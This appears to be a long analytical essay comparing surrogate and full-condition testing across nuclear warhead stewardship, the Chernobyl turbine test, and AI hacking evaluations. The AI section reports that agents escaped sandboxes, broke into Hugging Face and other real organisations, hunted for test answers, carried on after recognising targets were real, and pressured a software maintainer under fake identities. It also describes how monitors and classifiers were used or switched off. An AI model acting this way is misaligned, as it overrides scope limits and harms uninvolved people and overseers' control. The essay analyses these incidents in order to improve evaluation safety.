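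Explosive tests found other faults that might have gone unnoticed without them. The W80, a cruise missile warhead, had worked at ordinary temperatures, but gave an unexpectedly poor result when designers exploded one at the cold end of the range it had to withstand. They then modified the design. This kind of example probably supports explosive testing better, because the designers already had results from explosions and still failed to predict the effect of the cold.

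Livermore has since applied QMU to the W80. Its officials told GAO that they had listed the credible ways the warhead could fail and calculated a margin and an uncertainty for each, and that this had increased their confidence in the warhead. They based the list on observable problems, such as redesigned parts, new manufacturing processes and the effects of age. This is a sensible start, but a list made this way is most likely to miss surprises like the one the cold test produced.

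### The annual assessment

Since 1995, the directors of the three laboratories have had to report every year on each type of warhead and say whether they need an underground test to settle any doubt about it. Congress later wrote these assessments into law and also required one from the commander of US nuclear forces. These officials can therefore ask for an explosive test if the surrogates prove inadequate, but they have kept concluding that they don't need one.

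These assessments deserve weight because the assessors have access to the secret data and would be blamed if a warhead failed. But the assessors also run or depend on the stewardship programme, and the moratorium rules out the explosive tests that could prove them wrong. They have never asked for such a test, which is consistent with a sound arsenal but also with a fault that nobody has found.

The United States aims to be able to conduct an explosive nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. A 2022 policy assumes that the test would use a warhead from the stockpile and "limited diagnostics", meaning few measurements. Such a test would mostly show whether that one warhead worked, which was also the weakness of many earlier tests. A test designed to improve computer models of warheads would need more instruments and probably more time.

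### The call to resume testing

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because other countries had testing programmes. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reported that his meaning was unclear. China's last publicly known nuclear test was in 1996 and Russia's in 1990, and the Department of War does not run the American test site.

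Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for nuclear weapons testing, interpreted Trump's testing order narrowly. He said on Fox News that he expected "systems tests" and "noncritical explosions", which would test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion, as Defense Daily's *Trump* reported. On that reading, the order required little that NNSA was not already doing. But when CBS asked Trump about underground detonations, he replied that the United States would test "like other countries do, yes", according to The Washington Times (2025).

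"Like other countries" may refer to very small nuclear explosions. The State Department has said since 2019 that Russia has carried out experiments with some nuclear yield, and in February 2026 it accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. Both countries deny the charges. *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, the Palestinian outlet Sama News' summary of a New York Times report, says that the international test-ban monitors detected no explosion on that date and that American intelligence agencies disagreed about the evidence. Very small tests are extremely hard to detect, so the monitors' finding doesn't rule one out.

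Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators on 24 March 2026 that the administration had made no decision about a testing programme. He did not rule out full-scale underground explosions, and he said that Chinese and Russian tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" (The Straits Times, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*). The same week, the commander of US nuclear forces supported the latest certification of the arsenal. He said the departments had told him they had "sufficient testing" to be satisfied that the warheads were reliable (Air Force Times, *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*).

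Wright was just as definite about the technical question at a Senate hearing on 13 May. He said that the laboratories' leaders and the commander had again certified the arsenal on the basis of non-explosive tests, but that a president might have "other reasons" for a nuclear test. The fullest account is *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, from Russia's state news agency TASS, but *Wright*, by the American trade reporter Salem (2026), describes his position the same way.

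The two sides therefore often argue about different things. Some supporters want explosive tests for technical reasons, either to check that ageing warheads still work or to try new designs. Others want to put pressure on Russia and China, or to match what they believe those countries are doing. A very small nuclear test might serve the second group's purpose but, like other surrogates, it would not reproduce a full explosion. Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA, says such tests would provide extra information that stewardship doesn't need, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

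Opponents' strongest argument is that if the United States resumed explosive testing, Russia and China would feel free to follow and could use the results to catch up, as Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues. The United States has carried out far more tests than China and has better computer models than either country. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, has said that his country would respond in kind. Testing a valve or thruster under full operating conditions does not carry this risk of prompting other countries to test nuclear weapons.

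New warheads could strengthen the technical case for testing, because past tests provide less evidence about a design the more it differs from those tested. Williams (2026) told Congress in April that NNSA would no longer define itself "solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The agency is modernising seven types of warhead at once and plans further concepts. The National Research Council committee had said that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was close enough to ones already tested, but that they needed better ways to measure closeness.

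By July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee had told NNSA to brief Congress on its readiness for an explosive nuclear test. On 30 September NNSA set off a large chemical explosion under the Nevada site to improve the detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that engineers placed the charge in a large cavity about 300 metres down, to imitate a way of muffling a secret test. The newspaper adds that the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

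Outside scrutiny of the Nevada site has become harder. In the summer of 2026, the chair of a federal safety board wrote to Congress that officials had denied the board unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous activities there (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, November 2026).

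## The Chernobyl turbine test on a working reactor

In April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing an electrical generator driven by steam from a working reactor. The test ended in explosions that destroyed the reactor. The danger came from the reactor supplying the steam, whereas in explosive warhead tests it comes from the component under test.

An advisory group on nuclear safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported on the accident twice. Its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. It recorded 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency workers, 203 cases of radiation sickness and the evacuation of 135,000 people. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, revised the explanation of the accident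 and reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet commission.

### Power for the cooling pumps

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps have to keep running. If Chernobyl lost outside power, diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. The designers planned to fill the gap with the turbines, which were heavy enough to keep spinning and generating electricity for a while after their steam stopped. Chernobyl's staff needed a turbine to power an emergency cooling pump this way for 40 to 50 seconds.

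The plant's design basis relied on this, but Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a test of it. A trial at Unit 3 in 1982 had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. Engineers modified the equipment, but tests in 1984 and 1985 also failed. The 1986 test, the fourth according to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016), was meant to try a new voltage regulator.

The test used a real plant to reproduce the design-basis conditions as closely as possible. The timing was convenient because Unit 4 was about to stop for maintenance. The Soviet commission saw nothing wrong with the aim but thought the test should have taken place before the unit entered service. Loss Prevention Bulletin notes that opinions differ on whether anyone should run such an experiment on a nuclear plant.

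Parts of the test were still simulated. A button installed for the test imitated the accident signal, and four of the reactor's main circulating pumps served as the load in place of the emergency pump. Those four pumps were also cooling the core, so water flow through the reactor would fall as the turbine slowed.

According to INSAG-1, staff had let the reactor shut down as the turbine test began in earlier tests, but in 1986 they kept it running so that they could repeat the test if necessary. This made the test more dangerous and less realistic, since the reactor would have shut down in a real blackout. Running the reactor also added nothing to the electrical result, because a turbine's remaining energy depends on its speed once the steam is cut off.

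### Why the reactor was unstable

In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite sustains the chain reaction by slowing neutrons down. Water carries the heat away and also absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and makes more steam. Engineers call this a *positive void coefficient*. At high power, the fuel's rising temperature slows the reaction more than the steam speeds it up. INSAG-1 put the threshold for this at about 20 percent of full power, or 640 megawatts (MW) of heat. Below that level, a rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

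Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods that absorb neutrons. After a reactor's power falls, xenon, a by-product that also absorbs neutrons, builds up, and the operators have to pull rods out to keep the reaction going. The *operating reactivity margin* was the amount of absorption left in the core, measured as an equivalent number of rods. The plant's rules required staff to shut the reactor down at once if the margin fell to 15 rods.

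Most of the control rods were dangerously flawed because lowering them from the fully raised position first sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each of these rods, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water aside, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

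### The night of 25–26 April

The programme called for a test at 700 to 1,000 MW, or 22 to 31 percent of full power. Operators began reducing power just after 01:00 on 25 April. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the programme required, so that it wouldn't start by accident. Then the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test. The reactor ran at about half power for another nine hours, with its emergency cooling still disconnected.

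The operators resumed reducing power at 23:10. At 00:28, with the reactor already down to about 500 MW, they switched from one automatic control system to another, and power fell to 30 MW. They pulled out more control rods to overcome the xenon, but could raise the power only to 200 MW. At about one o'clock they decided to run the test at that power.

The operators had meanwhile blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. They also started two more pumps, so all eight were running. The extra flow left very little steam in the core, and the incoming water was only about 3°C below boiling. A small rise in power could now produce a lot of steam.

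At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine. As it slowed, so did the four pumps it powered, and flow through the reactor fell by 10 to 15 percent over 35 seconds. INSAG-1, which relied partly on Soviet calculations, puts the start of the power rise at about 01:23:30. The Soviet commission later found no rise during the rundown and no readings that required action.

At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power had passed 530 MW and was rising fast, and after another six seconds instruments registered high pressure around the core. Soviet experts calculated that power had peaked at 100 times the reactor's normal maximum. Steam from shattered fuel burst the fuel channels and lifted the reactor's cover. A second explosion followed two or three seconds after the first.

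### From operator error to reactor design

The Soviet delegation in Vienna mainly blamed the operators. It admitted some design faults, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported some of them before the meeting began. But it did not mention that inserting the rods could increase power. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest this publicly, after they had trouble reproducing the surge from the steam effect alone. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

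INSAG-1 included the positive void coefficient in its explanation but called errors and violations the major factors. By 1992 the advisory group had changed its mind about several of them:

| Point in dispute | INSAG-1 | INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | The rules forbade it | The rules did not forbid it, but should have |
| The fall to 30 MW | An operator's mistake | Probably no operator error as such |
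| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and irrelevant to the explosion |
| Blocking the two-turbine shutdown | A violation, because the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Required at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The margin of rods | A printout warned the operator that it was too low | The operator probably did not know it |

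The computer stood about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. According to the commission, it recorded the rod positions on tape at 01:22:30, but only after the accident did specialists at another plant use the tape to calculate the margin, which was eight rods. The operators also thought of the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread across the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

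INSAG-7 still calls some of the operators' critical actions badly judged, and it most strongly criticizes the changes they made to the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test and later served three years in prison, thought that even INSAG-7 was wrong. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected its claim that the high flow had brought the water to boiling at the bottom of the core. He had an obvious interest in clearing his name, but his objection does not bear on the flaw in the rods. The advisory group said it could not be certain what had started the surge, and that this hardly mattered because several of the reactor's weaknesses could have done so.

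### Who should have approved the test

INSAG-1 found that electrical specialists had proposed the test and written its procedure. People at the plant assumed the test could not affect nuclear safety, and it went ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group.

The Soviet commission agreed that the test had been misclassified, because it changed the power supply of essential equipment and interfered with protective systems. The commission thought the reactor's designers, its scientific managers and the regulator should all have approved it. But the rules of the time did not require the plant to ask any of them.

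The Chernobyl plant was testing one component, but the test put the whole system at risk. Someone who understands only the component is therefore a poor judge of whether such a test is safe. The risk to the whole system also helps to explain why the American nuclear regulator did not ask plants to recreate pipe breaks. An AI hacking test that reaches real computers carries a similar risk.

It is less clear that outside approval would have prevented the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet authorities had approved the reactor's design although it broke their own safety rules, and the regulator was part of the same state apparatus that built and ran the plants. The designers knew about the flaw in the control rods, but a reviewer would also have needed to know about it and be independent enough to act.

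### Leaving the plan, and knowing when to stop

At 200 MW the test could probably still have answered the electrical question, since the turbine was real and spinning. But the reactor was in a state that nobody had planned or analysed, so there was no longer a basis for running the test on it. The test was neither a full-condition test nor a controlled substitute for one.

The original plan to run the test at 700 MW also lacked a sound basis because, according to the commission, nobody had calculated or measured the void coefficient below half power. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, but said that this needed further study.

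INSAG-7 says that when a procedure turns out not to work, the test should stop while people evaluate any change by a planned process. The staff at Chernobyl had a reason to stop at 00:28, when the power fell far below the planned range. They also had a numerical stopping rule, a minimum margin of 15 rods, but they had already broken it on the morning of 25 April. The margin was 13.2 at 07:10, and the reactor ran for hours afterward without harm, which probably made the rule seem less important.

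INSAG-1 recommended giving one senior member of the operating staff complete authority over safety. A stopping rule needs someone who can enforce it, but Dyatlov was senior and was overseeing the test. The commission also describes a system of rewards and penalties that encouraged staff to put electricity production before safety. It would have been more useful to give the authority to stop the test to someone who was not responsible for finishing it.

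INSAG-1 says that the operator should have shut the reactor down at 01:22:30, when the printout appeared. If the commission is right about the rods, this might only have caused the explosion a minute earlier. The commission believed, subject to further study, that from about 00:30 no emergency shutdown could have worked without damaging the core. A stopping rule for a dangerous test therefore has to apply while stopping is still safe, and the people who write it have to know how the system behaves when it is stopped.

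### Whether the flaw would have shown itself anyway

The test was arguably little more than the occasion for the accident. Some experts consider a 1975 accident at an RBMK in Leningrad a forerunner of Chernobyl's. The commission described how a reactor could reach much the same state without any mistake by its staff. If an automatic system cut a reactor from full power to 200 or 300 MW, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods in about an hour, and any attempt to shut down might then set off the same surge. The commission quotes a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, the Soviet reactor research centre, who called such an accident "inevitable".

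This makes it plausible that some RBMK would eventually have exploded, but it doesn't show that Unit 4 would have done so that night, or that its operators would have run it at 200 MW with so many rods out without a test to finish. The argument partly excuses the operators, but it is a poor defence of the test, because the risk of a reactor running away at low power is a strong reason not to experiment on it there.

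Engineers had found the flaw before the explosion. They measured the effect of the rods in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 itself. The chief designer told the other plants about it and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but the plants never adopted the limit. According to INSAG-7, many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they accepted the known gap in Starliner's thruster tests.

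Less than six weeks after the explosion, Soviet engineers announced their main remedies. They would keep the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, raise the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30, and forbid running four of the main pumps below 700 MW.

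## Testing AI hacking ability in closed networks and on the live internet

Like the turbine test at Chernobyl, a test of an AI model's hacking ability can endanger much more than the component being tested. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems, and models under test at a British government institute targeted real people and organisations. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic then searched its old test records and found three more break-ins, the earliest from April. OpenAI and Anthropic thought they had blocked internet access during their tests, while the British testers had left it open on purpose.

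### From single puzzles to real networks

The simplest simulated test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. The tester hides secret text, the flag, on a computer, and the model has to break in and find it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, set such puzzles for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level puzzles, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. However, each puzzle tests a skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that puzzles poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders do.

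In a cyber range, the model has to combine these skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from the first look around to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

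Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and the improvement from three to six could easily be chance. But an attacker may need only one success, whereas the owner of a safety valve needs it to work every time. A model with a 30 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

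This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which was true in The Last Ones but often isn't in a real network. AISI says that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. It therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

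A success proves that the model has at least that much ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues, although it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. A failure is harder to interpret. The original version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI had also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model's results were still improving at that limit. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

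AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. However, a set-up error had given both Astra models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside.

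Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A range with active defenders would help close this gap. After its Mythos Preview tests, AISI said it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response, which could show whether a model works quietly and quickly enough to avoid being stopped. But people defending a test range would probably be expecting an attack, and ordinary security staff usually aren't.

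Testers can also let a model attack real products in a laboratory. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63 percent success rate for GPT-6 Astra on the easiest of these tasks, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in real browser software, and the model also found two previously unknown ones. Such tests resemble firing live ammunition at an aircraft component, because the target is real but most of its surroundings are missing.

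Real products matter in these tests because the results have to support conclusions about real systems. OpenAI defines its highest level of hacking danger, Critical, partly by whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Success against an invented company can't establish that a model has this ability unless other evidence shows that the result carries over to real systems.

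A live network is at the top of the scale, and AISI has tested models on one, its own research platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to access other people's work and data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. The test was close to full operating conditions, and consent was simple because AISI owned the network.

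### Why testers switch off safety classifiers

Testers need to know what a model itself can do, because that determines how strong its safeguards have to be and because an attacker might find a way around them. If testers left the model's safety classifiers on, they would largely be measuring how well the classifiers block hacking requests.

Classifiers can also hinder legitimate work. After the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, the safeguards of American models hindered its staff's attempts to analyse what had happened, so they used a Chinese model instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

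Switching off the classifiers makes the test more dangerous, because testers remove a safeguard while asking the model to attack as hard as it can. They depend mainly on the sandbox, the instructions and the model's safety training. Testers sometimes weaken this training too. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models in its July tests refused fewer hacking requests than usual.

But testers don't have to switch off everything. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts a person can run without affecting the score, as long as the model stays within the rules. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI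 had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used its connection to break out of the sandboxes.

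The agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Ninety-three percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

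Some of the agents plainly noticed that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. One described the attack in its reasoning as arguably unauthorised, but weighed this against its goal. Another hesitated, then treated a message from a fellow agent as authorisation. Others refused to take part. Even so, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. This fits OpenAI's account that the agents were narrowly pursuing test answers.

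The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Outside Hugging Face, they broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used other people's accounts on four services. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

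Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, but those leading the response did not know what the messages meant. By 8 July, the agents had found another way onto the internet. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reviewed the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover its response to the first warnings.

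OpenAI withdrew the research model that had done most of the damage and began isolating its sandboxes more strictly. It now requires the model's reasoning to be monitored in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The people who want to continue therefore bear the burden of proof, and the dispute over Starliner's return was about who should bear it.

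### Anthropic's past tests and the shared contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, in three incidents, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had supplied the test environments, had left the connection open, so no model had to break out of its environment to get online.

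| Model | Who or what it reached | Did it take the target for part of the exercise? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | At first, but it eventually recognised that the system was real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | 15 systems that ran a harmful program it had published, including one at a security company | Yes, after considering that the internet might be real | Continued, using credentials taken from the security company |
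| An internal research model, in one run | One company's internet-facing application | Yes, until it found evidence that the target was real | Stopped |

Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the program would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It had been told that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to dismiss evidence that it did. This false description weakened the model's own restraint, which was one of the few safeguards left in the test. Anthropic thinks an accurate description might have changed the model's behaviour.

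Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' motives. This view is reasonable for the research model, partly reasonable for Mythos 5, and harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the system was real. In two of its runs, however, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic is also somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped, but each model was in a different situation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

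Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but developers run so many tests that even this low rate produced three break-ins. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so these incidents might never have come to light without the review. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It promised to monitor test records more widely and check its contractors' systems more rigorously.

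OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident with one of its own models in another test run by Irregular. The model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. The testers had again told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model apparently mistook the site for part of the exercise, and found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. It paused the tests and added safeguards, and OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation and monitoring with outside testers.

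According to OpenAI, Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. When several developers use one contractor, an error in its test environment can affect all of them, so its tests are not independent of one another even though the contractor is independent of the developers.

### The institute's tests with the internet on

AISI's July test was deliberately riskier. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges, with classifiers off and internet access on. The agents were supposed to use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would.

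AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow.

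AISI had opened the internet connection itself and relied on the agents to use it only as intended. No agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI's instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but according to OpenAI, the instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

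The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and the classifiers were off. AISI said it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Willison's view is better supported, at least about the agents leaving the permitted scope. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI had reported that every model it tested sometimes attempted prohibited or out-of-scope actions in its hacking tests. Axios reported a figure of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

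The test provided evidence unavailable from a closed range, because real people had to decide whether to trust the agent. But it was a poor way to measure how often a model would take unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the rules. The misconfiguration can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, since some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed for the intended solution.

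AISI's general security monitoring raised the first alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to notify the users concerned. AISI later ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It is now building monitoring that can block actions during a test, as well as finer controls on internet access. It will also check that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

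### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI reported a test for similar behaviour in which the developers, software projects and internet targets were all simulated. AISI again switched off the classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

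A simulation like this lets testers compare models under similar conditions and see how changing the instructions affects their behavior. Even when AISI explicitly said that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack, which suggests that unclear instructions were only part of the problem. Testers could not separate the effect of unclear instructions from other causes nearly as well in the live test, and repeating it would have exposed more people to attack.

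The exact rate is less informative about real use. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have said no, so the reply may have raised the number of attacks. Astra could also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or attack more freely because it thinks nobody can be hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did in Anthropic's test. AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

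AISI found information from earlier incidents useful for this kind of assessment, but warned that testers also need to find failures no previous model has shown. A developer's clean results are similarly limited, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The case for and against live-network tests

Supporters of live tests can point to what a closed range leaves out. Real attackers can look things up, fetch new tools and deceive people, and real networks contain defenders and forgotten equipment that no tester thought to simulate. A developer that relies on closed tests could therefore underestimate its model and release it with weak safeguards. OpenAI argued that the Hugging Face incident showed that abilities measured in simulations do apply in the real world. The incident is useful evidence for this,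 but because it involved many agents sharing discoveries, it shows much less about what one agent could do alone.

The main objection to live testing is that it can affect people who have not agreed to take part. AISI could consent to an attack on its own platform, and a company could invite one on its network, but an agent with open internet access can easily involve somebody else. The security company in Anthropic's second incident was never a target, and Mythos 5 had no information about the company when it published the program. An owner's consent therefore makes a live test acceptable only if the tester can keep the agent inside the owner's network.

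Open internet access can also make the result less valid. If an agent finds the answers online, its score no longer measures the skill the task was designed to test. The agent may show an even more worrying ability in how it gets them, but testers have to reconstruct what happened from logs and have no planned comparison for it.

Testers might instead supply tools through a restricted connection. OpenAI's package service was such a connection, and it became the way out of the sandbox. Restricted connections can still be useful, but testers have to assume that the model will attack any service they connect to the sandbox. Filtered access, real products in a laboratory, and networks whose owners have agreed to the test would together provide much of the realism of the open internet. They would leave out the reactions of people who don't know about the test, because nobody can get those people's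 informed consent beforehand without changing how they react.

The incidents interrupted outside testing as well as the developers' own work. Irregular paused its tests of OpenAI's models, and AISI stopped the related tests and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported new disclosures from two outside testers on 4 August. Stopping was sensible when nobody knew how many other tests had open connections, but a long pause would also be dangerous because outside tests are among the few checks on developers' claims about their own models.

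OpenAI said its review would cover how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and that it wanted to preserve rigorous independent testing. Better rules could prevent another accident, but could also give the company more control over the people checking its models. AISI's interruption seems to have been short, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates to 3 September.

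## Testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons

A full-condition test of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons would require someone to make one. That would be a crime, so nobody can agree to such a test the way a company can agree to a hacking test on its own network. Every test is therefore a surrogate, and testers have no real case to check it against. Nuclear laboratories, by contrast, can compare their margins and uncertainties with records of old explosions.

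Most of these tests try to measure or predict uplift. They range from written questions, which cost little and involve no human participants, to months of laboratory work.

### From written questions to laboratory work

In the simplest test, testers ask a model factual questions about biology. They can repeat this test for every new model, but it mainly measures recall. *BioTIER* (2026) distinguishes such tests from applied benchmarks, in which models attempt research tasks, and from uplift studies, which measure whether people do better with a model's help.

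The Virology Capabilities Test, a harder written test, has 322 questions on troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent. But whoever wrote each question had already decided which facts mattered and described them in technical terms. A novice alone in a laboratory would have to do both before asking the model anything.

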